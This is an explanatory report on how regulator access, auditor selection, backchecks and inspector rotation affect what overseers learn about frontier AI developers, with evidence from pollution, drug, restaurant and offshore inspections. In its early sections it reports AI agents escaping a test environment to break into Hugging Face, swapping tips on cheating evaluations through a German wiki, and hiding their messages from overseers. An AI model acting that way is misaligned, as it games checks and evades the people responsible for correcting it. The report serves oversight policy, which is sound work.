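# How regulator access and audit design affect what inspectors learn about AI developers

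## What an inspector needs to learn and why self-reports need checking

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what governments, customers and the public know about the safety of these models comes from self-reports, meaning any statements a company makes about its own safety. These include the results of tests run before a model's release, notices issued when something goes wrong, and sometimes full reports on the risks the developer thinks the model poses. Self-reports can be careful and honest, and they often contain detail that nobody outside the company could have produced. But the company has a product to sell, and readers usually cannot check its statements against the underlying records.

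Regulators of polluting factories, drug plants and nuclear reactors faced this difficulty long before AI, and they send people to look. The terms for such checks overlap. Here, an external audit is an outside body's check of a company's claims or practices against evidence or a standard. An inspection is a check by or for a public authority, usually with legal powers behind it. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, to include the study of a whole organisation, and defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". The distinction matters in practice because a model can do well on every evaluation while an audit of the same company finds that staff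 tested a different version from the one they released.

### What the developer knows

Economists call the gap between what a company knows about itself and what an inspector knows information asymmetry. In AI, the gap starts with which models exist, because developers use models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that the asymmetry is greatest for these internal models. A released model leads to user complaints, independent research and press coverage. An internal model leaves hardly any such evidence, so a regulator has no reliable independent way to learn what the company is running, what it can do or what staff use it for. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, since regulators need information to oversee internal models but could only compel developers to provide it if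 that oversight already existed. Internal versions may also lack the public product's refusals and filters, and may have permission to change the company's code or start training runs, so testing the public product reveals little about them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It also reported that OpenAI had paused access to the model. A day later, OpenAI disclosed that other internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* pointed out that the public had access to none of these models. An inspector with a right to examine only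 released products could not have examined them.

An inspector also needs to know the conditions of a test. A published score means little without the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and whether its safety filters were on, since filters can hide what a model is able to do. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

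Developers also hold the incident logs, and their employees may have doubts they never write down. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case involving both. For about two months, OpenAI's agents, models that act over many steps without a person directing each one, used a nearly dead German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Outsiders could work out what had happened because researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It was luck that the agents had used a site with such a record.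 In the Hugging Face incident, they swapped messages through one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services, which has no public edit history.

Companies have begun to publish more incident reports. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of AI misbehaviour and promised to disclose such cases more systematically, but it added that the six did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. To judge the frequency, an inspector would want to know how many runs there were, how many similar cases occurred, and who chose these six. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated that companies decide how, when and what to report. The European Union is a partial exception, because its AI Act obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents,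 but even there the developer is normally the first to know that there is something to report.

### Channels and grades of access

An inspector can learn about a developer by testing the model, reading documents, going through logs, interviewing staff or being on site. Tests show how a model behaves in situations the inspector thought of, but they cannot reveal a model the company never mentioned. Documents show what managers knew and who approved a release, though the company wrote them. Logs record events more directly. The most useful logs are transcripts, which are stored records of single model runs. They contain the model's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. There may be far too many transcripts to read, and the chain of thought may be getting less informative. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations of its GPT-6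 Astra model found a substantial decline in how much this text can reveal about misbehaviour.

Interviews reveal worries that nobody wrote down, provided employees can talk without risking their jobs. Of these channels, only presence on site lets an inspector notice things without having asked for them. Kwon and Casper contrast AI oversight with that of US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on the premises with real-time access to monitoring data.

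For the model itself, people in the field speak of three grades of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms over from software testing:

- **Black-box access:** the inspector writes inputs and sees outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the inspector also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words.
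- **White-box access:** the inspector can examine everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the activity those weights produce on a given input, and can train the model further.

The possible inputs to a language model are practically endless, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter and can miss a rare failure. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an inspector can search for failures more efficiently, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues add a separate kind of access, called outside-the-box, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the findings of the company's own tests. No level of access to the model itself includes these, so an inspector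 who had all of its weights could still be unaware that the company's safety team had advised against release.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system under audit and works regardless of the system's internal design. This seems compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum for all audits may not be enough for a high-stakes one.

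The labels need some caution. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, grey-box access means the operating records (logs, prompts, traces of what agents did) without the model's internals. Two inspectors with "grey-box access" might therefore hold quite different things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, avoid some of this by describing model access, information about the model and time separately. The time an outside evaluator gets before release runs from none at all, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. Shortage on any of these counts makes false negatives likelier, meaning dangers that exist and that the evaluator does not find. The resources can partly stand in for one another, at least in the experiments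 of Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

### When a false report pays

Regulators still have a good reason to use self-reports. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that self-reporting saves enforcement resources, because an authority doesn't have to look for people who come forward. The saving depends on the reports being mostly true, which depends partly on what a company can expect to happen if it lies.

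Suppose a developer has found a problem with a model and must say in a report whether one exists. Hiding it brings a gain, perhaps an earlier release or a quieter week in the press. Let *a* be the chance that an audit takes place, *d* the detection probability (the chance that an audit which takes place finds a problem that exists) and *F* the penalty for a false report. A company that cares only about expected cost will lie when

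gain > *a* × *d* × *F*.

In this example, the gain from lying is 1 and the penalty is 20. If the regulator audits half of all reports (*a* = 0.5) and the audits are superficial (*d* = 0.05), the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5. That is less than the gain, so lying is still worthwhile. Auditing every report raises the expected penalty to 1, which only equals the gain, and *a* can go no higher. If the regulator instead keeps auditing half the reports and raises *d* to 0.4, the expected penalty is 4 and lying is no longer worthwhile.

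*Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) gives a reason to doubt that a larger fine works as well as a better audit. In its model, the expected penalty is the probability of an inspection, times the probability that the inspection uncovers the breach and leads to a penalty, times the fine. If firms could not influence these terms, raising the fine would deter them as well as improving the audit. But the model lets a firm spend money on being hard to inspect. A factory can set up spotless dummy sections for inspectors to sample, or buy land so that sensors at the fence sit further from the chimney. More frequent inspections and larger fines make such spending more worthwhile, and a firm that is harder to inspect has less reason to avoid pollution. The result can be more pollution than before, unless concealment does little to lower the odds of discovery.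 More thorough inspections avoid this problem in the model because they make concealment less effective. Heyes concludes that where firms have much control over how inspectable they are, regulators should lean towards fewer and deeper inspections. AI developers seem to fit that description, since they decide much about which logs to keep and which models to show.

Real reports are also rarely a plain yes or no. *Regulation with Competing Objectives, Self-Reporting, and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2007) models a firm that chooses what share of its emissions to report. The firm pays a tax on each unit it reports and a higher penalty on each unreported unit that an audit reveals. If the tax is at least as large as the expected penalty, which is the penalty times the chance of an audit, the firm reports nothing. Otherwise it reports the amount at which the chance that an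 audit, if it happens, would reveal more equals the tax divided by the expected penalty. With a tax of 1, a penalty of 4 and a 50% chance of audit, that ratio is one half, so the firm reports the median of what an audit would reveal, and it reports less if audits detect less.

The tax matters for AI policy too, because it stands for whatever a developer loses by reporting honestly. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia, who warned that companies may hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. In the simple model, treating companies harshly for honest reports increases what they gain by lying.

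### What a clean result is worth

The detection probability also affects how much a clean audit result should reassure the public. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers have a hidden problem, and assume for now that auditors never raise a false alarm. Auditors with *d* = 0.05 find 10 of the 200. The other 190 receive a clean result along with the 800 sound developers, so a developer with a clean result still has a 190 in 990 chance of having a hidden problem. That is about 19%, less than one percentage point below the 20% chance before the audit. With *d* = 0.8, auditors find 160 and miss 40, so the chance after a clean result is 40 in 840, or about 5%.

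The two clean results could look identical on the front page of a report. Casper and colleagues therefore insist that auditors state their access and methods. Without that information, nobody can estimate *d*, and "we found no evidence of a problem" has no definite meaning. If the better auditors also wrongly accuse 20% of the sound companies, a clean result is still useful, leaving about a 6% chance of a problem, but an adverse finding is now right only half the time (160 true findings against 160 false ones).

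Both examples are illustrations, and none of their numbers come from measurements of AI developers. They also leave out reputation, which can work in either direction, since a company may fear exposure as a liar far more than any fine, or may fear the headlines that follow an honest report. Evans and colleagues point out that misreporting can also surface through whistleblowers, journalists or accident, even without an audit. The examples omit honest error too, which is perhaps a large omission for AI. A developer whose tests miss a failure will report in good faith that the model is safe. No penalty for lying will change that, but a competent outsider might catch the failure. The 20% starting figure also depends on the audits, since companies that expect weak ones have less reason to fix their problems.

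The model also assumes that inspectors report the problems they find, but inspectors have interests of their own. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside groups examining OpenAI depend on the company's goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard to press it. An inspector who finds 40% of problems but reports only one in eight of them deters a company no more than one who finds 5% and reports them all.

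Several design choices affect these quantities. The chance of an audit depends on whether the law requires one or the company may decline, and on whether an incident triggers one automatically. Detection depends on inspectors' access and time, their knowledge of the industry from training or work experience, and whether the company knows when they are coming. It may also depend on how far inspectors are from the company. A regulator can station a resident inspector full time at one facility, and an AI developer can host an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company for an extended period with access close to an employee's. Whether inspectors report what they find depends heavily on who picks and pays them, and on whether anyone carries out a backcheck, a second, independent measurement that tests whether the first auditor told the truth. How much of a finding the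 public sees depends on redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, usually at the company's request.

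## Who chooses, pays and rechecks the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the clearest evidence on whether auditors report what they find comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to change how auditors were chosen and paid. They then measured pollution independently to check the auditors' reports.

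### Auditors who worked for the plant

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. Plants that didn't submit one risked closure. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

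A plant that disliked its report could hire a different auditor the next year, so auditors gained from a reputation for leniency. Judging by prices, many auditors probably skipped at least some of the measurements. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to end the audit requirement, complaining that the regulator never followed up on the reports.

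### The new rules

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew that 20% of readings would be rechecked, but not which ones.

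In the first year, the rules specified no penalty for auditors who did badly on a backcheck. In the second year, pay depended on how close an auditor's readings came to the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results never reached the regulator and affected nobody's pay. The researchers used them to compare ordinary audits with readings close to the plants' true pollution levels.

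### What the backchecks found

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks put only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or the authorities had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, the backchecks should also have found most plants in that band.

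The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which is odd if auditors were only trying to make their clients look good. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample. Such a figure was also unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

The table compares the two groups late in the second year. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and using it as the unit lets the researchers pool pollutants measured in different units. In the last two rows, the new-rules figures are the old-rules gap minus the reform's estimated effect.

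| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors reported a pass than backchecks did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| All pollutants: average gap between auditor's reading and backcheck | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

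False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some audit firms (15 of the 34 active in 2010) worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. The within-firm estimate for the gap between audits and backchecks points the same way but is too imprecise to rule out zero.

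Plants under the new rules also polluted less. A survey of both groups about six months after the last audits found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in these plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator used its severest measures, closure warnings and disconnection from utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. In terms of the earlier formula, the new rules raised *d*, the chance that an audit finds a problem, and plants cleaned up where *F*, the penalty, was large.

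The average effect depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the old-rules group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They estimate costs of around $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and call these numbers far from definitive.

The new rules did not stop plants from skipping audits. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year, despite the threat of closure. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some especially dirty plants skipped audits under the old rules.

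### Which part did the work

The 233 plants got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much any one part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. With higher pay but no backchecks, an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent readings. Backchecks would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants still chose their auditors, because plants would still favor lenient ones. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

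There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of accuracy pay and backchecks. In plants under the new rules, reported pollution drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. That suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful. But the bonus was not assigned at random, so the estimate holds only if nothing else changed for these plants at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks mattered by themselves, since auditors of old-rules plants reported more accurately after a recent backcheck of one of their clients.

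*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing third-party audits for AI, cites a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits as showing that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the audited firm. This seems to be the Gujarat trial. If so, the paper credits payment with the effect of a package that also included random assignment and backchecks.

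Gujarat's revised scheme of January 2015 has random allocation, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. J-PAL says software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them. 3ie's list of the adopted rules doesn't include an accuracy bonus, which is perhaps a pity given the jump in the second year. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

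### Extra inspections, chosen by lottery

The same team ran another experiment alongside the audits, on the regulator's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes this experiment, in which the regulator inspected more often but did not choose which plants got the extra visits. The sample was 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment, and a lottery assigned half of them to extra inspections. According to J-PAL, each plant in that half was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The number of inspections more than doubled.

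Compliance rose only slightly in the extra-inspection group. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits. Softer treatment of these plants doesn't seem to be the reason. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the extra-inspection group, and the paper's supplement reports no sign that they followed up differently.

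When inspectors chose which plants to visit, half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of the regulator's behaviour to the experimental data and used it to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the model, because no group of plants received extra inspections of the regulator's choosing, but it fits the pattern of penalties. A random visit will often find a plant that is clean or slightly over the limit, and a slight breach usually brings little more than a letter or a citation. Doubling *a*, the chance of an inspection, therefore changes little for a plant that faces almost no penalty.

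The regulator chose which plants to inspect better than a lottery would have, even though it had poor information on their pollution. The paper concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions. More truthful audits could presumably help by showing inspectors which plants to visit.

Random inspections can still be useful, both for reducing harm and for learning what a regulator might miss if it inspected only the sites it suspected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, found that randomly assigned inspections led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the following five years. It then used those inspections to estimate which workplaces benefit most, and calculated that better targeting could have averted 66% more injuries at no extra cost.

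The two Gujarat experiments are consistent about randomness. In the audits, random assignment kept plants from arranging a friendly auditor, and random backchecks kept auditors from knowing when they could safely cheat. In the inspections, assigning visits by lottery made no use of what the regulator knew about who was polluting.

### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

AI audits mostly resemble Gujarat's old system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is a company reviewing itself, a separate organisation paid by the company ranks higher, and the highest grade is an auditor with enforceable rights of access whom someone else appoints and pays. The paper notes that the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns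 that developers may select auditors who favour them, which could bias the evaluations. It proposes giving early access to models to auditors the developer did not select.

Brundage and colleagues propose milder remedies: payment that does not depend on the result, public registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These would probably help, but they don't by themselves stop a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. Gujarat's old system had a rotation rule and the threat of decertification, but its auditors still reported false passes on a large scale.

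Having a public body appoint the auditor would come closer to what worked in Gujarat. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) predicts that this would reduce conflicts of interest, though not if the auditor also sells the developer other services. It also predicts delays from the added bureaucracy, and says private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public authority would.

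Another difficulty is that few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and a lottery among them might pick one without the right skills for that model. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms working in 2009, all certified for a standard task, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could use. AI auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such settings, though this carries some risk of the auditor growing too close to the client.

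Gujarat's rules also fixed what auditors had to measure. An AI developer may be able to influence what its auditors ask, and assigning auditors at random would not prevent this. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of Pymetrics, a company that helped its auditors frame their questions in a "cooperative audit".

### Which AI claims a backcheck could test

A pollutant has a true concentration at a given outlet on a given day, and two people with the same equipment should get similar readings. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way, and the best candidate is a reported test score. If a developer reports that its model completed 3% of 400 hacking tasks, a second team can run the same model on the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. Models' answers vary from run to run, so chance could easily explain a score of 4% on the rerun. If the rerun gave 10%, the two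 scores would differ by about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce, and the developer would have to explain the difference.

Rechecking an AI model is in one respect easier than rechecking a factory, because a factory's emissions change between visits, whereas a developer can store a model and run exactly the same version months later. But the second team needs proof that it has the same version, with its safety filters set as they were in the first test.

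If a developer reports how many runs its monitoring software flagged, or what share of flagged transcripts a person read, someone else can also check those figures by recounting a sample of the logs. The sample should be random if the aim is to test a reported rate. If the aim is to find the worst incidents, the inspection experiment's results support following leads, although an AI regulator's leads may be poor, especially for internal models, and many of them will come from the developer. A recount will miss runs that nobody logged or that someone deleted, which are the AI equivalent of the plants that filed no audit.

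Repeating a measurement mainly checks whether it was reported honestly. Gujarat's backcheckers deliberately used the auditors' methods, so that a consistent gap would point to false reporting. If the method had been wrong, both sets of readings would have been wrong. Similarly, rerunning a developer's test can show that the developer reported the score truthfully, but not that the test measures anything dangerous. An outside team could design a better test, and a different result would be useful, but it wouldn't show that anyone had lied.

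Many of the most important safety claims don't rest on a measurement that a second auditor could repeat and compare. "The model cannot help build a weapon" is a claim about every possible way of using the model, so one success by an outsider would refute it, while a second failed attempt would add only modest support. "Our safeguards are adequate" and "the remaining risk is low" are judgements, and asking a second expert shows whether the two agree, not whether they are right. Paying auditors for accuracy might even do harm here, because it would reward them for guessing what the second reviewer would say.

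Agreement between reviewers is even weaker evidence if both use the same AI model to do the checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats this as a problem of correlated misses. If a developer and its auditor each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, they will both miss 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2). With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, that rises to 12%.

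## Inspector training, rotation and surprise visits: US drug plants and restaurants

Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants, so a second measurement could expose a false reading. Many inspections leave much more to the inspector's judgement. In drug manufacturing, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets broad standards for ten areas of a plant's work, including equipment, laboratory controls and records. It gives its investigators wide latitude in applying them. Two honest investigators might therefore disagree about the same plant, and the result would depend partly on which one the agency sent.

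### How much depends on the investigator

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011), in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, found considerable differences between FDA investigators, which depended partly on their training and experience. Their earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, gives detailed figures for 14,162 inspections of 3,753 plants by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003.

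Each inspection received one of three grades: no action, voluntary action or official action. Official action meant that the FDA would recommend a sanction, from a warning letter to prosecution. Macher and colleagues studied what made this grade more likely.

The statistical model estimates the effects of the investigator and the plant separately. This is possible because several investigators inspect most plants over the years, and each investigator visits many plants. Comparing investigators' records alone would be unfair, because some may get the more difficult plants. If a plant that usually passes gets a bad grade when one investigator visits, and the same thing happens at other plants on her list, the model attributes that pattern to her. It also accounts for the kinds of drugs a plant makes, changes of owner, the reason for the visit, the previous result and the FDA district office.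 The strictest version gives each of the most frequently inspected plants its own term, so it compares different visits to the same plant.

The FDA tries to vary which investigator visits which plant, but this isn't as good as assigning investigators at random. A plant can deteriorate between visits, and the model may then attribute the decline to the investigator who happened to arrive afterwards.

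In the draft, 309 investigators had done enough inspections to have their effects estimated individually, and about 18% of them differed detectably from the average. On average, the investigators in that 18% raised the chance of an official-action grade by 17 percentage points, and the strictest raised it by 44 points. Some investigators were about 20% less likely than the median one to impose a sanction.

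### What training changed

The FDA runs courses for working investigators. Investigators were more likely to give an official-action grade after a course on industrial sterilisation, and less likely after a course on either active pharmaceutical ingredients (the compounds that give a drug its effect) or pre-approval inspections. The basic and advanced drug courses had no detectable effect, and neither did the number of other courses taken. Because the model has a term for each of the busier investigators, these estimates largely come from comparing the same person before and after a course.

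The draft reports the three effects as plus 26, minus 33 and minus 22 percentage points, but its own results table doesn't support numbers that large. The table gives probit coefficients of 0.24, −0.40 and −0.26 for the three courses, which can shift a probability by at most about 9, 16 and 10 points. Perhaps the draft's numbers are relative changes. The directions of the effects are more reliable, since they stay the same in comparisons of visits to the same plant.

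A course might help an investigator notice a fault that others would miss. It might also change how she judges things that any investigator would notice, by teaching her that an odd-looking process is harmless or that a familiar fault deserves a formal sanction. Either effect could explain the increase after the sterilisation course. The decreases after the other two courses are hard to explain by better detection alone. They look more like a change of judgement, although investigators who had become more sympathetic to manufacturers would produce the same pattern.

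Nobody can settle this from the FDA data, because they record the grade and not the plant's true condition. To separate what investigators notice from how they judge it, the agency would need something like Gujarat's backchecks. Two investigators would independently examine the same plant in the same week and list what they saw before grading it. For AI, a regulator could give several assessors the same transcripts containing known problems, count how many problems each assessor noticed, and separately compare how serious they thought each one was.

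Investigators who had done more inspections in the previous 12 months were also more likely to give an official-action grade. Inspections from the year before that had no effect or, in the strictest version of the model, a negative one. Macher and colleagues take this as a sign that inspectors' skills fade. The direction is plausible, but the size again looks wrong, because the draft reports a 20-point increase for an investigator with ten recent inspections rather than five, while the coefficient allows an increase of about two points.

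Differences between inspectors can also discourage companies from making improvements. Manufacturers and FDA investigators both told the researchers that plants were reluctant to change their production processes. A plant that has changed nothing can argue that the last investigator approved its process, so the next one should too, but it loses that argument if it improves the process. Inspections prompted by a new or altered process were also more likely to end in sanctions. For the same reason, an AI developer might hesitate to replace a safety procedure that one auditor had already accepted.

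### New inspectors in Florida's restaurants

Florida sends inspectors to restaurants unannounced, and on average the same inspector visits three or four times before another takes over. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) studied 426,831 of these inspections at 60,976 restaurants. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning inspectors.

| Violations per inspection | Returning inspector | New inspector | Raw gap | Gap after adjustment |
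|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.47 | 2.01 | 37% | 17.5% |
| Risk factors | 2.36 | 3.05 | 29% | 14.6% |
| Non-critical | 3.54 | 4.31 | 22% | 12.7% |
| All | 7.38 | 9.36 | 27% | 13–18% |

The adjusted gap compares a new inspector with one returning for a second visit, after accounting for the restaurant, the month and how strict each inspector generally is.

The number of violations recorded at a restaurant jumps when a new inspector arrives, drops sharply on her second visit and then barely changes until someone replaces her. Restaurants presumably fix some of what she finds on her first visit, which could explain the drop but not the jump when the next inspector arrives.

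Jin and Lee found little sign that the state sends new inspectors to dirty restaurants, which could have explained the gap. A restaurant's previous result hardly predicted whether it would get a new inspector, whereas retirements and new hires in the area did. The gap remained when they used only the inspector changes that resulted from such staffing events.

Restaurants might also learn their inspector's priorities, but this appears to explain little of the jump in violations under a new inspector. If an inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the owner will scrub the bathroom and neglect the fridge, and a successor who checks temperatures will find more violations. Inspectors do differ, but if this caused the jump, it should be much bigger when the new inspector's priorities are far from the old one's, and the effect was small. When a new inspector is generally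 65% stricter than her predecessor, she finds only 1.9% more critical violations as a result of the restaurant having prepared for the wrong person. There was no detectable effect for risk factors, and the effect for non-critical violations was in the opposite direction.

Jin and Lee therefore favour a third explanation, declining attention. On a first visit, the inspector doesn't know the restaurant's weak spots, so she looks everywhere. Later she concentrates on the places where she found problems before, or just tries less hard. They attribute between 48% and 67% of the raw gap to this decline. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections also reported 18% to 27% more violations, which fits the idea that people look harder when the work is new to them. This finding contrasts with the FDA result on recent practice, though a restaurant inspector works through a 55-item list and probably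 needs less technical skill than a drug plant inspector.

Still, nobody watched these inspectors at work. Jin and Lee infer attention from the gap that remains after accounting for other explanations, and a returning inspector could also be going easy on an owner she has come to know. They consider corruption unlikely because only 1.6% of regular inspections lead to a fine, the average fine is $861 and a separate office sets it. This argument is good evidence against bribery but weaker evidence against friendliness. The paper's first version treated an inspector who hides a violation as equivalent to one who doesn't look for it. The regulator loses the same information either way, but the remedies may differ, since a better checklist could help an inspector who has stopped looking but would do little about one who hides what she finds.

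Jin and Lee also simulated two reforms. Assigning inspectors at random within each district would raise the share of visits by new inspectors from 27% to over 80% and increase the number of recorded violations by 11% to 18%, depending on the type. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have an effect 12 to 17 times larger.

That comparison seems to favour training, but it implies that recorded critical violations would more than triple, so the strictest inspector must be very unusual. It is unknown whether a course could make other inspectors as strict, or whether all of her citations were deserved. Florida already required at least 120 hours of training in an inspector's first year and 20 hours a year after that, yet large differences between inspectors persisted. Rotation is a more certain way to get a modest improvement, but it would require more travel, since Florida's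 inspectors tend to work near their homes.

Unlike the plants under Gujarat's old rotation rule, Florida's restaurants don't choose their next inspector. A new assessor at an AI developer has much to learn, so a regulator could keep one assessor and add a new person at each visit. This costs more than replacing the assessor but retains what the first one has learned.

### A second inspector on the oil platform

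*The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) estimates the effect of team size on inspections of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Inspectors reach the platforms by helicopter. When bad weather closes off part of a district, inspectors who had planned to go there join colleagues on flights to the platforms that are still accessible. The study uses these changes in team size because the weather is outside the regulator's control. A plain comparison of larger and smaller teams would mislead if the regulator sends larger teams to the platforms it is most worried about.

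Adding an inspector led to more severe sanctions, not just more recorded violations. Inspectors could issue a warning, order the company to stop using a piece of equipment, or shut down the whole platform. A shutdown could cost a large platform over $900,000 a day, so an inspector might understandably hesitate to order one alone. A government investigation found that platform staff made remarks like "there goes my bonus" to discourage inspectors from writing up violations. Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest that inspectors may resist such pressure better when another inspector is present. A larger team can also divide the work, with one person reading the paperwork while another tests safety devices, so some of the added severity may come from better evidence.

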